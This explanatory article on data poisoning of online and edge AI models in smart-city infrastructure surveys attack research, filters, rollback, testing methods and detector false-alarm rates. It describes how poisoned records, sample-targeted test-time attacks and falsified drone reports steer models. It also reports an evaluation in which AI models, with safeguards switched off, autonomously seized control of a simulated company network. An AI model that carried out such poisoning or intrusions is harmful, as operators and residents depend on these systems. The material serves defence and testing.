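The smart-grid paper warns that an attacker could cause outages by making a grid operator underestimate demand, but its experiment concerned the output of a single plant and is far from showing that poisoning would cause a power cut. The plant also has to measure its real output every hour, because the model learns from it. An operator who compared those measurements with the predictions would see the typical error more than double even at the lowest level of poisoning.

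### What the attacker started with

The experiment shows that well-chosen false records can spoil a simple online model, but it gives the attacker full control of the cache from the start, with no need to impersonate a terminal.

At a real plant, that control would be hard to obtain. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the sensors take a reading every second, and each value in the dataset is an hourly average. A single temperature reading that is 10°C too high raises the hourly average by less than 0.003°C. To falsify a whole record, the attacker would have to control up to four kinds of sensor for an hour, or the computer that calculates the averages. At 5%, the attacker falsifies 478 records, about 20 days' worth, and at 20%, about 80 days' worth.

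The data were not really a stream either. The repository supplies the records already shuffled and lists no date or time by which to sort them, although Zhu and colleagues write in the smart-grid paper that they kept the records in sequence to preserve the relationship between one hour and the next. Air temperature usually changes gradually, so in a real stream a false record might stand out as a sudden jump from the hour before. In shuffled data, sudden jumps are normal, so a false record would be harder to notice this way.

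Shuffling the data also removes seasonal changes. A model that has to follow real changes is harder to protect than one whose task never changes, because a defence may misclassify the changes as an attack. The experiment may therefore understate the danger in this respect, though it may exaggerate it in another.

The only defence the researchers tested was keeping values within their normal range. They describe the attack as covert because its false records are mixed in with genuine ones on a graph, while those from the offline attack form a visible cluster. They did not run a detection program on either attack's records.

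They also call poisoning more covert and more harmful to a power grid than false data injection, in which an attacker alters live sensor values to mislead an already trained system. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks on industrial systems, notes that the two overlap when a system later retrains on the altered data, as an online learner always does. The review adds that injected data must obey the laws of physics to escape detection. Each value in the false power-plant records had to be plausible only on its own, so checking whether the temperature, pressure and humidity were consistent with each other might have exposed them.

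### What an attacker needs to know

In earlier research, Wang and Chaudhuri assumed an attacker who knows the whole data stream in advance. They found that if the learning rate starts high and falls quickly, the first few records largely determine the model, so the best attacks concentrate on the beginning of the stream. If the rate stays constant and the attacker cares only about the final model, the best time to attack is near the end.

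It is harder to keep a model wrong throughout its use than to make it wrong at one chosen moment. This helps protect a city, which uses its model every day, from an attacker who wants lasting damage, but not from one who only wants the ice warning off on one particular night.

An attacker cannot see future readings, but *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) showed that one can plan with estimates from past data instead. The attacker estimates what is likely to arrive, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The paper proved that, if the pattern of the data does not change, the disadvantage of not knowing it is at most proportional to the error in the attacker's estimate. In the simplest case, four times as many observations halve the upper limit on this disadvantage. An attacker who watches a road sensor for a winter before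 interfering could therefore plan almost as well as one who knew the pattern exactly.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, worked out how far an attacker can move a model by altering the correct answers in each batch. For a simple linear model with very large batches, the best attack has this result:

final weights = honest weights + d × (attacker's weights − honest weights), where d = 1 ÷ (1 + C)

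C is the penalty the attacker incurs for altering the answers, for instance through a greater risk of discovery. Suppose the model sorts roads into icy and safe, and the attacker wants every answer reversed, so the attacker's weights are the honest ones with their signs changed. If C is 3, d is 0.25 and the weights shrink to half their size but keep their signs, so every classification is still correct. If C is 0.5, d is about 0.67, the signs flip and every classification is wrong. As C falls, the model's accuracy therefore stays perfect until C reaches 1, then drops to zero.

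An operator who monitors only accuracy could fail to see such a collapse coming. The damage is noticeable earlier in a model that predicts a quantity, because its error grows gradually as the weights change, as it did in the power-plant experiment.

Small batches help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues studied a greedy attacker, who considers only the next update. With C at 1, this attacker moves the model an average of 75% of the way to the target when the model learns from one record at a time, 55% with batches of ten, and 50% with very large batches. Experiments with neural networks on real images showed the same general behaviour. A node that lacks the memory for large batches is therefore easier to steer, much as a slow roadside unit made I-SIG easier to mislead. The smart-city experiment used caches of thousands of records, which were far too large for this effect to matter.

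### Models that adapt without correct answers

The ice model receives the correct answer an hour after each prediction, but a roadside camera's model usually doesn't, because no one records whether the shape in the fog was a cyclist. Some models adapt without correct answers, using test-time adaptation. One approach adjusts the weights to make the model more confident in its answers. Another updates the averages that the model uses to rescale its inputs, so that a foggy picture looks more like the clear ones from training.

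This lets an attacker affect how the model interprets other people's pictures. Suppose a model rescales brightness by the average of each batch of ten pictures. If nine honest pictures each have a brightness of 40 and the attacker's has a brightness of 240, the average rises from 40 to 60, and the model treats the honest pictures as unusually dark. Real attacks make subtler changes to many such averages inside the network.

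*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a few malicious inputs substantially reduced the accuracy of models that learn from live data, as tested on standard sets of distorted images. In one experiment, the attacker needed to poison only a small fraction of each batch. In another, the attacker prepared the malicious inputs on a substitute model, and these inputs also worked against several other methods of adaptation.

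Most earlier attacks reduced the model's accuracy overall or on a whole class of object, which an operator might notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that targets individual inputs and is meant to leave the model's output on others unchanged. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker creates it while the model is in use and never touches the training data. Testing a model before installation can reveal some ordinary backdoors, but it cannot detect this attack because the attack happens later.

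The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that constant updating also makes models more resistant to traditional poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a fixed dataset once. Its subjects for future research include slow poisoning, in which small amounts of false data gradually shift a model without detection.

### Filtering out suspicious records

One defence is to discard records that look wrong before the model learns from them. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022), a study of controllers that plan from recent measurements, notes that live data are less likely than stored data to have been checked thoroughly.

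Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared several filters. The weakest only limits the overall size of a record, and they proved that an attacker can always get past it quickly. A better filter calculates the centre of each class from clean data and rejects records too far from the centre of their own class. The most effective, called the slab defence, measures distance only along the line between the two centres. For the ice model, it would ignore differences unrelated to freezing and reject a record labelled "safe" that lies far towards the icy side.

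These filters also discard honest data. In experiments where a tenth of the stream was false, the models usually made the fewest mistakes when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the honest records. A stricter filter removed so many honest records that the models learned too slowly.

The results also depended on how hard the task was. Honest records quickly undid the damage when the task had few inputs and clearly separated classes, but the damage lasted longer when there were many inputs. In one theoretical example with 10,000 inputs, false records numbering a tenth of the honest ones caused errors on at least half of the first million honest records. The power-plant model has only four inputs, so a good filter might have protected it well.

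For a model this simple, a filter needs little more than a few stored averages and limits. But it must be set up with clean data, which become outdated. A filter set up in October might reject readings from the first hard frost in December, which the ice model needs to learn from.

Another approach is to train the model to tolerate bad data. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested adversarial training on five learners for data streams in IoT networks. At the strongest level of poisoning, the best scores were 0.904 out of 1 against false labels and 0.933 against random noise. Both attacks are crude, though, and Wang and Chaudhuri found that reversing labels did less harm than changes calculated to damage the model most.

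*Data contamination detection and defense algorithms for IoT edge computing* (Liu, Lv and Guo, 2025) adds random noise to training pictures and changes how the model measures its errors. With a fifth of the data contaminated, this method was 2.4–6.9% more precise than the methods it was compared with. But its advantage was almost the same on clean data, so it seems to improve the model in general rather than make it especially resistant to contamination.

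### Testing, slowing down and rolling back

A node can also check the model after each update. It keeps a set of trusted examples, tests the new weights on them and rejects the update if the error has risen too much. This would very probably have exposed the power-plant attack, which multiplied the mean squared error by more than five even at the lowest level. The test most easily detects attacks that maximise the total error. It could miss an attack on a few chosen inputs, or reject a correct update after the city has resurfaced the road, because the old examples no longer describe the road.

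Slower learning limits the damage from a brief attack. If α in the ice example were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the false outcome would lower the weight by only 0.03. But accurate readings would repair the damage just as slowly, and the model would take longer to adjust to real changes. If a tenth of the outcomes remained false, the weight would still end up around 0.6.

Wang and Chaudhuri recommend averaging the weights over many recent updates, so that no small group of records has much influence. They did not test how well this resists attack.

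If poisoning gets through, the operator can roll back to an earlier copy of the model, but only if someone can tell when the attack began. The node also loses everything it has learned since then, unless it has kept the records and can retrain on the unpoisoned ones. A node that handles only numbers can easily keep them, since a year of hourly power-plant records takes up about 350 KB.

Pictures and large models need far more space. The table gives rough estimates for the four-weight power-plant model and for a camera model with a million weights, assuming 150 KB per picture.

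| Defence | Power-plant model | Camera model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trusted examples | 8 KB | 30 MB |
| Average of recent weights | 32 bytes | 4 MB |
| 30 earlier copies of the model | Less than 1 KB | 120 MB |

The board in the smart-city experiment has 512 MB of permanent storage, so even the camera model's defences would fit, although the 30 copies would take almost a quarter of the space. Processing time could be a tighter limit, because the camera would have to process 200 extra pictures after every update. It could instead collect pictures during the day and update once at night, but then it would adapt more slowly.

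### When no defence comes with a guarantee

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied when a defender can be sure that a model trained on a long series of datasets will still learn correctly. The models they studied limit how far each dataset can move the weights. Whether the defender can be sure depends on how often the attacker interferes, how large the changes are, and whether the false data push in a consistent direction or only add noise.

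| Attack | Can the defender guarantee correct learning? |
|---|---|
| A limited number of datasets, with changes of any size | Yes, with a check on successive updates |
| A constant share of datasets, with limited noise | Yes, and the right settings speed up learning |
| A constant share of datasets, with unlimited noise | No |
| A constant share of datasets, with a consistent push | No, even if each change is small |

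An update may move the weights a long way because the new data are false, or because accurate new data are correcting a model that earlier false data had spoiled. The check in the first row distinguishes these cases. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the remaining difference is too large, the node rejects the new data.

The calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. The matrix has 16 entries for the power-plant model but would have a trillion for a camera model with a million weights, so the larger model would need an approximation.

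The power-plant attack falls into the last row, since it alters the same share of every batch and pushes the model steadily towards a larger error. A sensor that always reads half a degree too warm also belongs there. Hu and Duan prove that there are cases in which no method of the kind they studied can guarantee correct learning, because steadily false data look statistically the same as a real change. This does not mean that every such attack succeeds. On the icy road, the readings alone cannot show whether a sensor is wrong or the road has become warmer, though a technician with a separate thermometer could find out in a few minutes.

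## Testing a city's edge AI against these attacks

Since filters can miss false data, a city has to find out how its own devices behave when they receive it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidelines for edge AI, in effect since 15 July 2026, offer a place to start. They are advice, not law, and the Centre describes them as a baseline that operators of critical systems may need to exceed. They have three pillars:

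- Protecting against adversarial use of AI is mostly about detection. Operators record what is normal for each class of device, watch for departures from it, and have the device isolate itself or enter a safe mode when a departure passes a set limit. This should work even when the device has lost its connection to the cloud.
- Protecting AI systems covers models, credentials and suppliers. Operators sign every model and configuration file, check the signature before loading it, give each system its own identity, and wipe the devices they retire.
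- Protecting users and business processes covers privacy, human control and fallbacks that work without the AI, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring closes.

### Knowing what is deployed

The Centre asks organisations to list every edge system that uses AI, because a city can't test a device it doesn't know it has. Its definition of AI includes plain if/then rules and planning programs, so I-SIG would be on the list even though it has no trained model. For each system, the operator notes what it does, whether it affects anything physical, what happens if it fails, and whether someone can take over by hand. The operator then classes it as safety-critical, business-critical or operational.

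The list also has to stay current. A camera bought to record video may start counting cars after a software update, and the traffic department may never find out. The Centre recommends linking the list to the process that approves changes, so that a new AI feature triggers a review.

Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. Of the AI systems in use in OT, 26% could send data or commands back to the control system, and respondents didn't know whether another 26% could. One reason they didn't know is that the AI, the cloud service and the control equipment often come from different companies, none of which documents what the combination can do.

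### Four questions about a junction camera

The Centre suggests applying its advice to one real device first, by asking what the device decides on its own, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it, and what the fallback is.

Suppose the city chooses a camera above a junction. A model in the camera counts the cars waiting on each of the four approaches. Every few seconds the camera sends the counts to the edge node in the roadside cabinet, and the node sets the green times.

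The camera and the node together decide how long each green light lasts. As with I-SIG, they can't give two crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

The counts are the obvious input, but the decision depends on several others:

| Input | How it could be false | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The view of the road | A large photograph of a queue hangs in front of the lens | Anyone who can reach the camera, which becomes a lying terminal |
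| The counts sent to the node | A laptop sends invented counts | An unchecked sender, or one with a stolen credential |
| The map of lanes within the picture | A lane boundary now includes a row of parked cars | Someone with a maintenance password |
| A new version of the model | The new model ignores one approach | Someone who controls the update server or its signing key |
| The time of day | The node runs its night-time plan at 8 am | An unchecked sender posing as the time server |

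An attack on one junction can at worst cause a long traffic jam, which might delay an ambulance. If every junction has the same camera with the same flaw, an attacker could jam traffic across the city and time it for an evacuation.

The fallback is a fixed timetable that is stored in the signal controller and needs no camera. It works well when a camera breaks, because the node can detect that the counts have stopped. It is less useful against false counts, which keep arriving and look normal, so a person or program must first detect that they are false.

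### From answers to tests

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends regular tests with spoofed sensor data, malicious configuration changes and deceptive inputs. For the junction camera, the answers above lead to these:

- Send counts from a laptop that has no credential. The node should reject every message and raise an alert.
- Send counts with the credential of a camera that the city retired last year. If the node accepts them, nobody revoked the credential.
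- Record genuine messages in the rush hour and send them again at midnight. The node should recognise them as old.
- Show the camera a photograph of a queue. The count will probably rise, so the test is whether the node checks it against the stop-line detector.
- Move a lane boundary through the maintenance account. Somebody other than the person who made the change should receive a notice.
- Raise the count on one approach by one car per cycle, and record how far it gets before anyone reacts.
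- Disconnect the camera and time how long the node takes to switch to the timetable.

Testers should write down the expected result before they begin. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever happens.

The tests should also cover the checks between the AI and the equipment. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, flagging unusual values and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety. Such checks should stop a count of 60 cars in a lane that holds 20, but they may not stop the slow increase in the list above.

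### Replaying recorded data

The cheapest way to test a detector is to run it on a public dataset of recorded attacks. Anyone can repeat the test, it harms nobody, and it allows a fair comparison between two detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning this way, using records from one power plant.

A recorded attack continues unchanged after the detector blocks a device, whereas a real attacker would try something else. The recording also doesn't include road traffic, drivers or an operator, so it can't show what an undetected attack would do to the city. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) warns that wrong labels, artificial network traffic and quirks of a particular dataset can all inflate results. Testing on a second dataset exposes some of these problems, but the paper argues that it cannot replace a test on real,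 resource-limited hardware that handles harmless and malicious traffic together.

### Joining real hardware to a simulation

A testbed can supply that hardware while a simulation supplies the surroundings. Yousefi, Bhattacharjee and Debroy (2024) used this method in *Intent-driven Data Falsification Attack on Collaborative IoT-Edge Environments* to study drones that film a site and look for objects in the video. The drones share the work with an edge server because their own computers are slow and drain the battery.

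Each drone regularly reports how much energy it has used. The server reserves enough capacity for every drone to meet its deadlines and divides the rest like this:

drone's share = fraction of its battery used ÷ sum of these fractions for all drones

Suppose four drones have each used 40% of their batteries, and the server can take on 20 more tasks. It divides that capacity in proportion to the battery use each drone reports, so it takes five tasks from each. If one drone falsely reports having used 60%, its share rises to 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or a third. The server now takes nearly seven tasks from that drone and only about four from each of the others, so their batteries drain faster.

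Yousefi and colleagues used Nvidia Jetson TX2 boards as the drones' computers and a Dell tower PC as the server, and simulated the flying and the batteries. Most runs had four drones, with one or two sending false reports, and another set of runs had eight, with three sending them. The attacker aimed to do one of four things: save the compromised drones' energy, drain the uncompromised drones' batteries, make those drones miss their deadlines, or overload a drone by under-reporting its energy use.

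When two of the four drones were compromised and sending false reports, the server classed one of those two as critically low on battery after about 18 reports instead of 26, and gave it extra help from then on. One compromised drone among four identical ones could not drain the others or make them miss deadlines, but two could do both. Across all settings, compromised drones saved up to 50% more energy, and attacks meant to harm the other drones succeeded up to 61% of the time.

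When the falsification in a report exceeded a certain size, it helped the other drones instead of hurting them, because the server stopped sharing work with the drones sending false reports. The researchers found the most damaging size only by experiment, and they think it can't be predicted because too many factors affect the server's decisions. A recorded dataset could not have revealed this effect, since the server's response changes what happens next.

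The experiment does not show that the attack is hard to detect, because Yousefi and colleagues ran no detection program. They assume that the system detects any false amount outside a certain range and misses any amount inside it. They also assume that the attacker already controls the drones. They use formulas to calculate the energy for flying, so the test leaves out gusts of wind, which might hide a false report or make an honest one look suspicious.

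The equivalent setup for the junction camera would use a real camera and a real cabinet computer in a workshop, with a traffic simulator that supplies the cars and responds to the lights. It would show whether the node can check signatures and plan the lights in the time available.

### Simulating the city

A simulation of the whole road network can show how disruption spreads between junctions. The I-SIG experiment covered a single junction, but in a city centre a queue at one junction can block the one behind it. With 200 junctions in the model, testers can look for the five cameras an attacker would choose, and the city can protect those first.

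Such a simulation can't show whether anybody could get into those five cameras, because the testers assume that somebody can. The result also depends on how the simulated drivers behave. If a third of them follow navigation apps around the jam, it may shrink or move to a residential street. Testers can check the model by simulating a real disruption, such as a day when the signals at a major junction failed, and comparing the simulated queues with those the city recorded.

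### A supervised field test

Tests on the street can involve the city's real cameras, credentials and staff. They may reveal mistakes that simulations omit because nobody knows about them, such as a default password that an installer never changed, or alerts that go to the address of somebody who has left.

A field test has to be small. The city might test one junction at 3 am, with a technician beside the manual controls, after telling the emergency services and getting permission from the companies that own the camera and the network. There is hardly any traffic at that hour, so the test can show that a false count gets through but not how long a queue it would cause at 8 am.

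A shadow test partly solves this problem. The timetable runs the real lights during the rush hour, while a copy of the node receives the real counts with false ones added and records the green times it would have set. The copy doesn't control the lights, so the false data doesn't delay any drivers, but the test also can't show how a queue would build up over several cycles. Feeding the recorded green times into the simulation gives an estimate of this.

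### Measuring harm, cost and time

A model's error is a poor measure of harm. If the camera counts three cars too many at 3 am, nobody may notice. The same error at 8 am can hold up hundreds of people. Testers should therefore measure the service itself, for example the total delay, the longest wait and the time an ambulance needs to cross the junction. For a steady attack, a rough formula is

harm = extra delay per hour × (hours until detection + hours until recovery)

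Suppose false counts make each of 1,200 cars an hour wait 15 seconds longer. Drivers then lose 18,000 seconds, or five hours, in total for every hour of the attack. The attack begins at 7:00, an alert appears at 7:05, and the queues take 20 minutes to clear once the timetable takes over.

Drivers lose about two hours in total if the operators switch to the timetable at once, but about seven if the operators hesitate for an hour. Such a delay is possible. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), an article on AI-run attack tools, quotes the security researcher Florian Roth, who says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can take an hour.

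Removing that hour takes little effort. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), recommends naming people who may take containment actions that their organisation has approved and tested in advance. In a city, this could mean letting the night-shift operator switch any junction to its timetable without phoning a manager.

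Drivers can lose more time during recovery than during the attack. If the timetable delays each car by ten seconds compared with a working camera, drivers lose a combined 3.3 hours in every busy hour. If the city needs five working days to replace the camera's credential, with four busy hours a day, they lose about 67 hours in total. A test should therefore continue until the camera is back in service with a new credential and a model that somebody has checked.

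Testers should also record the money, working hours, equipment and access that the attack required. A flaw that someone can exploit in ten minutes with a laptop is more urgent to fix than one that requires a crane and a month in a laboratory.

These costs can fall quickly. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that the security firm Forescout used AI to examine ten widely used network software packages for embedded devices. Forescout's researchers found 99 flaws in 90 hours and estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI, which is 17 times as long at about 170 working hours a month. An attacker would still have to turn a flaw into a working attack, but a cost estimate from two years ago is probably too high.

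### Ten impostors among 10,000 terminals

Time to detection depends on whether staff can pick the real alarms out of the false ones, which is harder than a detector's advertised accuracy suggests. Suppose a city has 10,000 terminals, ten of them impostors, and a detector that catches 97% of impostors but wrongly flags 1% of genuine terminals.

| | Impostors | Genuine terminals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
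| Flagged | 9.7 | 99.9 | 109.6 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.4 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector correctly classifies 97% of impostors and 99% of genuine terminals, but of the roughly 110 alarms it raises, fewer than ten are for impostors. Genuine terminals outnumber impostors by 999 to one, so the 1% it misclassifies trigger more alarms than all the impostors do.

The detector's accuracy, the share of all terminals it classifies correctly, is 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.9% a program would score if it never raised an alarm.

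Catching more impostors would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector caught all ten, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to nearly half. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate first.

The buyer should also ask what the false-alarm rate applies to. If each terminal sends a message every five minutes, the genuine terminals send about 2.9 million messages a day. A detector that judges each message separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would then raise roughly 29,000 false alarms a day.

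Requiring two alarms before anyone acts can help. If the detector's mistakes were independent, only 0.01% of genuine terminals, or about one, would trigger it twice in a row, and the detector would still catch nine of the ten impostors. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a camera that looks unusual one day because of the road it is on will look unusual the next day too.

The response should also depend on how reliable the alarms are. Suppose every flagged terminal were a junction camera like the one above, and every alarm switched its junction to the timetable for an hour. The hundred false alarms would delay drivers by about 333 hours in total. Stopping the real attacks would save only about 16 hours, because the timetable delays each car just five seconds less than the false counts do. Having an operator check each camera's live picture would take far less time, under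 four hours for all 110 alarms at two minutes each.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Researchers often test detectors on CICIoT2023, a public dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. In *CICIoT2023*, Neto and colleagues (2023) describe creating it by carrying out 33 attacks on a laboratory network of 105 devices. *Emulation-Based Dataset EmuIoT-VT for NIDS in IoT Systems* reports that only 2.4% of the 46.7 million CICIoT2023 records are harmless.

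This is the reverse of a city, and it flatters any detector:

| | CICIoT2023 | The city above |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are attacks | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Share of the detector's alarms that are real | 99.97% | 9% |
| Accuracy of calling everything an attack | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of calling everything harmless | 2.4% | 99.9% |

When Neto and colleagues tested five machine-learning methods only on separating attacks from harmless traffic, all five were more than 98% accurate. A program that labelled everything an attack would have been 97.6% accurate. The methods differed more on the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. One method scored only 81% because it often mistook harmless traffic for an attack, and in a city such false alarms would keep technicians busy.

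Some of the good scores may also come from memorized records. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that 54.8% of the valid records were exact duplicates in a version of the dataset with 39 measurements per record. Neto and colleagues shuffled all their records and used 80% for training and the rest for testing. With so many duplicates, the same records may appear in both the training and test data.

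*Intrusion Detection in Internet of Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) removed the duplicates from a dataset of messages sent inside vehicles. Its models still scored above 99% for accuracy, but their average F1 score, with each type of traffic counting equally, was only 0.76 to 0.82. Other studies had reported perfect scores.

A detector may also learn patterns specific to one network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Cantone and colleagues, who trained four detectors on one dataset. The detectors were nearly perfect on that dataset but did no better than chance on three others. A city should therefore insist on a trial with its own traffic.

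Detectors built for cities need the same scrutiny. In *Edge AI Bridge*, Subramanian, Prabu and colleagues (2026) propose a small computer between a city's devices and their gateway that looks for attacks in the traffic. On the CICIoT2023 dataset, the detector had an AUC of 0.972, which means it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless record 97.2% of the time. AUC does not show how many false alarms the detector would raise, because that depends on the threshold the operator sets.

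Subramanian and colleagues flag a record when its score is more than three standard deviations above the average for harmless traffic. If the scores follow a bell curve, this flags about 0.13% of harmless records. If they don't, it can flag as many as 10%. For 9,990 genuine terminals with one record each, that means about 13 false alarms with a bell curve and up to about 1,000 without one, although a second stage that looks for known attack patterns should remove some of them. The system responds in about 50 milliseconds, compared with 500 for a cloud service, but the time saved makes little difference if a person then takes an hour to decide what to do.

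News reports often give only one figure for a detector's performance. Al Hammadi, in *UAE engineer develops AI that detects home camera cyberattacks*, reports a detector that recognises 14 kinds of attack on home cameras with 97.45% accuracy. The detector may be good, but without the false-alarm rate nobody can tell how it would perform across a city.

Detectors struggle with spoofing in several of these tests. Neto and colleagues found spoofing traffic hard to tell from harmless traffic, and Subramanian and colleagues' detector was also slightly worse at detecting it. In CICIoT2023, spoofing means tricking a network into sending traffic to the wrong device, which is close to masquerading. A terminal that sends false data is even harder to detect, because the dataset describes features of the traffic, such as the size and timing of messages. A camera that sends a false count still sends a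 message of the usual size at the usual time, so a detector could score 100% on CICIoT2023 and miss it.

### Attackers that run on AI

Most of the experiments on traffic signals and shared training assume a human attacker with a particular target. Skilled attackers are scarce, so an operator could reasonably hope that none would bother with an obscure meter or an unusual brand of camera. Roth argues that AI agents have removed this protection, because they can examine every forgotten device with little effort.

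The clearest measurement comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, part of the British government. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong protections and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

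According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Automatic protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
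- The models started on a computer with access to the network, though without a login. A setup error also let them reach internal systems that the institute had meant to keep out of reach.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the machines lacked the latest patches.
- The network was small and had no cloud services.

The models had no internet access, which probably made their task harder.

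Zero Energy contained office computers and servers but no cameras or traffic signals, so the $168 is not the cost of breaking into a roadside cabinet. It is more relevant to an attack on the city's traffic control centre or a supplier's update server. It also excludes the cost of getting into the network.

Criminals already use AI in this way, though with simpler methods. CISA has responded to many incidents involving AI-run attack tools, including some at local governments and critical infrastructure. It says these tools exploit the same flaws as human attackers, but faster and against more targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees them targeting default or leaked passwords and configuration mistakes, the same faults behind the crosswalk prank and the open brokers.

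City testers should now assume that an attacker will try every device reachable over a network, including the obscure ones. They should also assume that the attacker can find new flaws in old firmware, may need minutes rather than days to move from one system to the next, and can make a serious attempt with a few hundred dollars. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models to match the Astra models' abilities during 2027, so the safeguards on commercial models will not keep such attackers away for long. The NCSC also advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

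AI changes much less about attacks in which someone has to climb a pole, hang up a photograph or warm a sensor. As network attacks become easier, a city that has so far worried mainly about physical tampering may have to shift some of its testing to the control centre.

Current attack tools are fast but generate a lot of detectable activity, so the NCSC recommends tripwires, such as a fake login that no member of staff would ever use. Genuine devices have no reason to touch a tripwire, so nearly every alarm is real, which almost completely avoids the base-rate problem. A city could register a nonexistent camera on its network and watch for attempts to connect to it. This wouldn't catch a terminal that sends false data, because it can do that without exploring the network.

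The city can also use these tools itself, as many began as legitimate programs for testing security. It could run one overnight against a workshop copy of the junction, but nobody should run one on live signals.

### Official guidance for cities

In April 2023 CISA and partner agencies from the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Smart Cities*. They warn that connecting previously separate systems can let an intruder in one reach the others. Besides the usual advice on passwords, patches and suppliers, they ask cities to train staff to run every critical function by hand and to plan for doing so, including by disconnecting systems from one another and from the internet. A city following this advice would have staff practise running the traffic signals without the junction camera.

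In December 2025, CISA and its partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where there is a good case for it, set rules for governing and testing it, and keep people and fail-safes in control.

Data Centre & Network News' *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027* reported in May 2025 that Britain's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice would form the basis of a global one. ETSI had published a version of the code that April and later turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers must test a system's security before they release it, and the organisation that runs it must test it again before use, with the developer's support. The standard also recommends using independent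 testers and regularly checking the logs for signs of poisoning or gradual change in the model's output.

None of these documents specifies how many false alarms are tolerable, how quickly a city should detect a false camera or how much delay is acceptable, so the city has to set those pass marks itself. The best time to do so is before it buys the cameras, because it can then write the tests into the contract. A supplier that has already sold the cameras has much less reason to lend one for the workshop, hand over the false-alarm figures or let outsiders try to break in.
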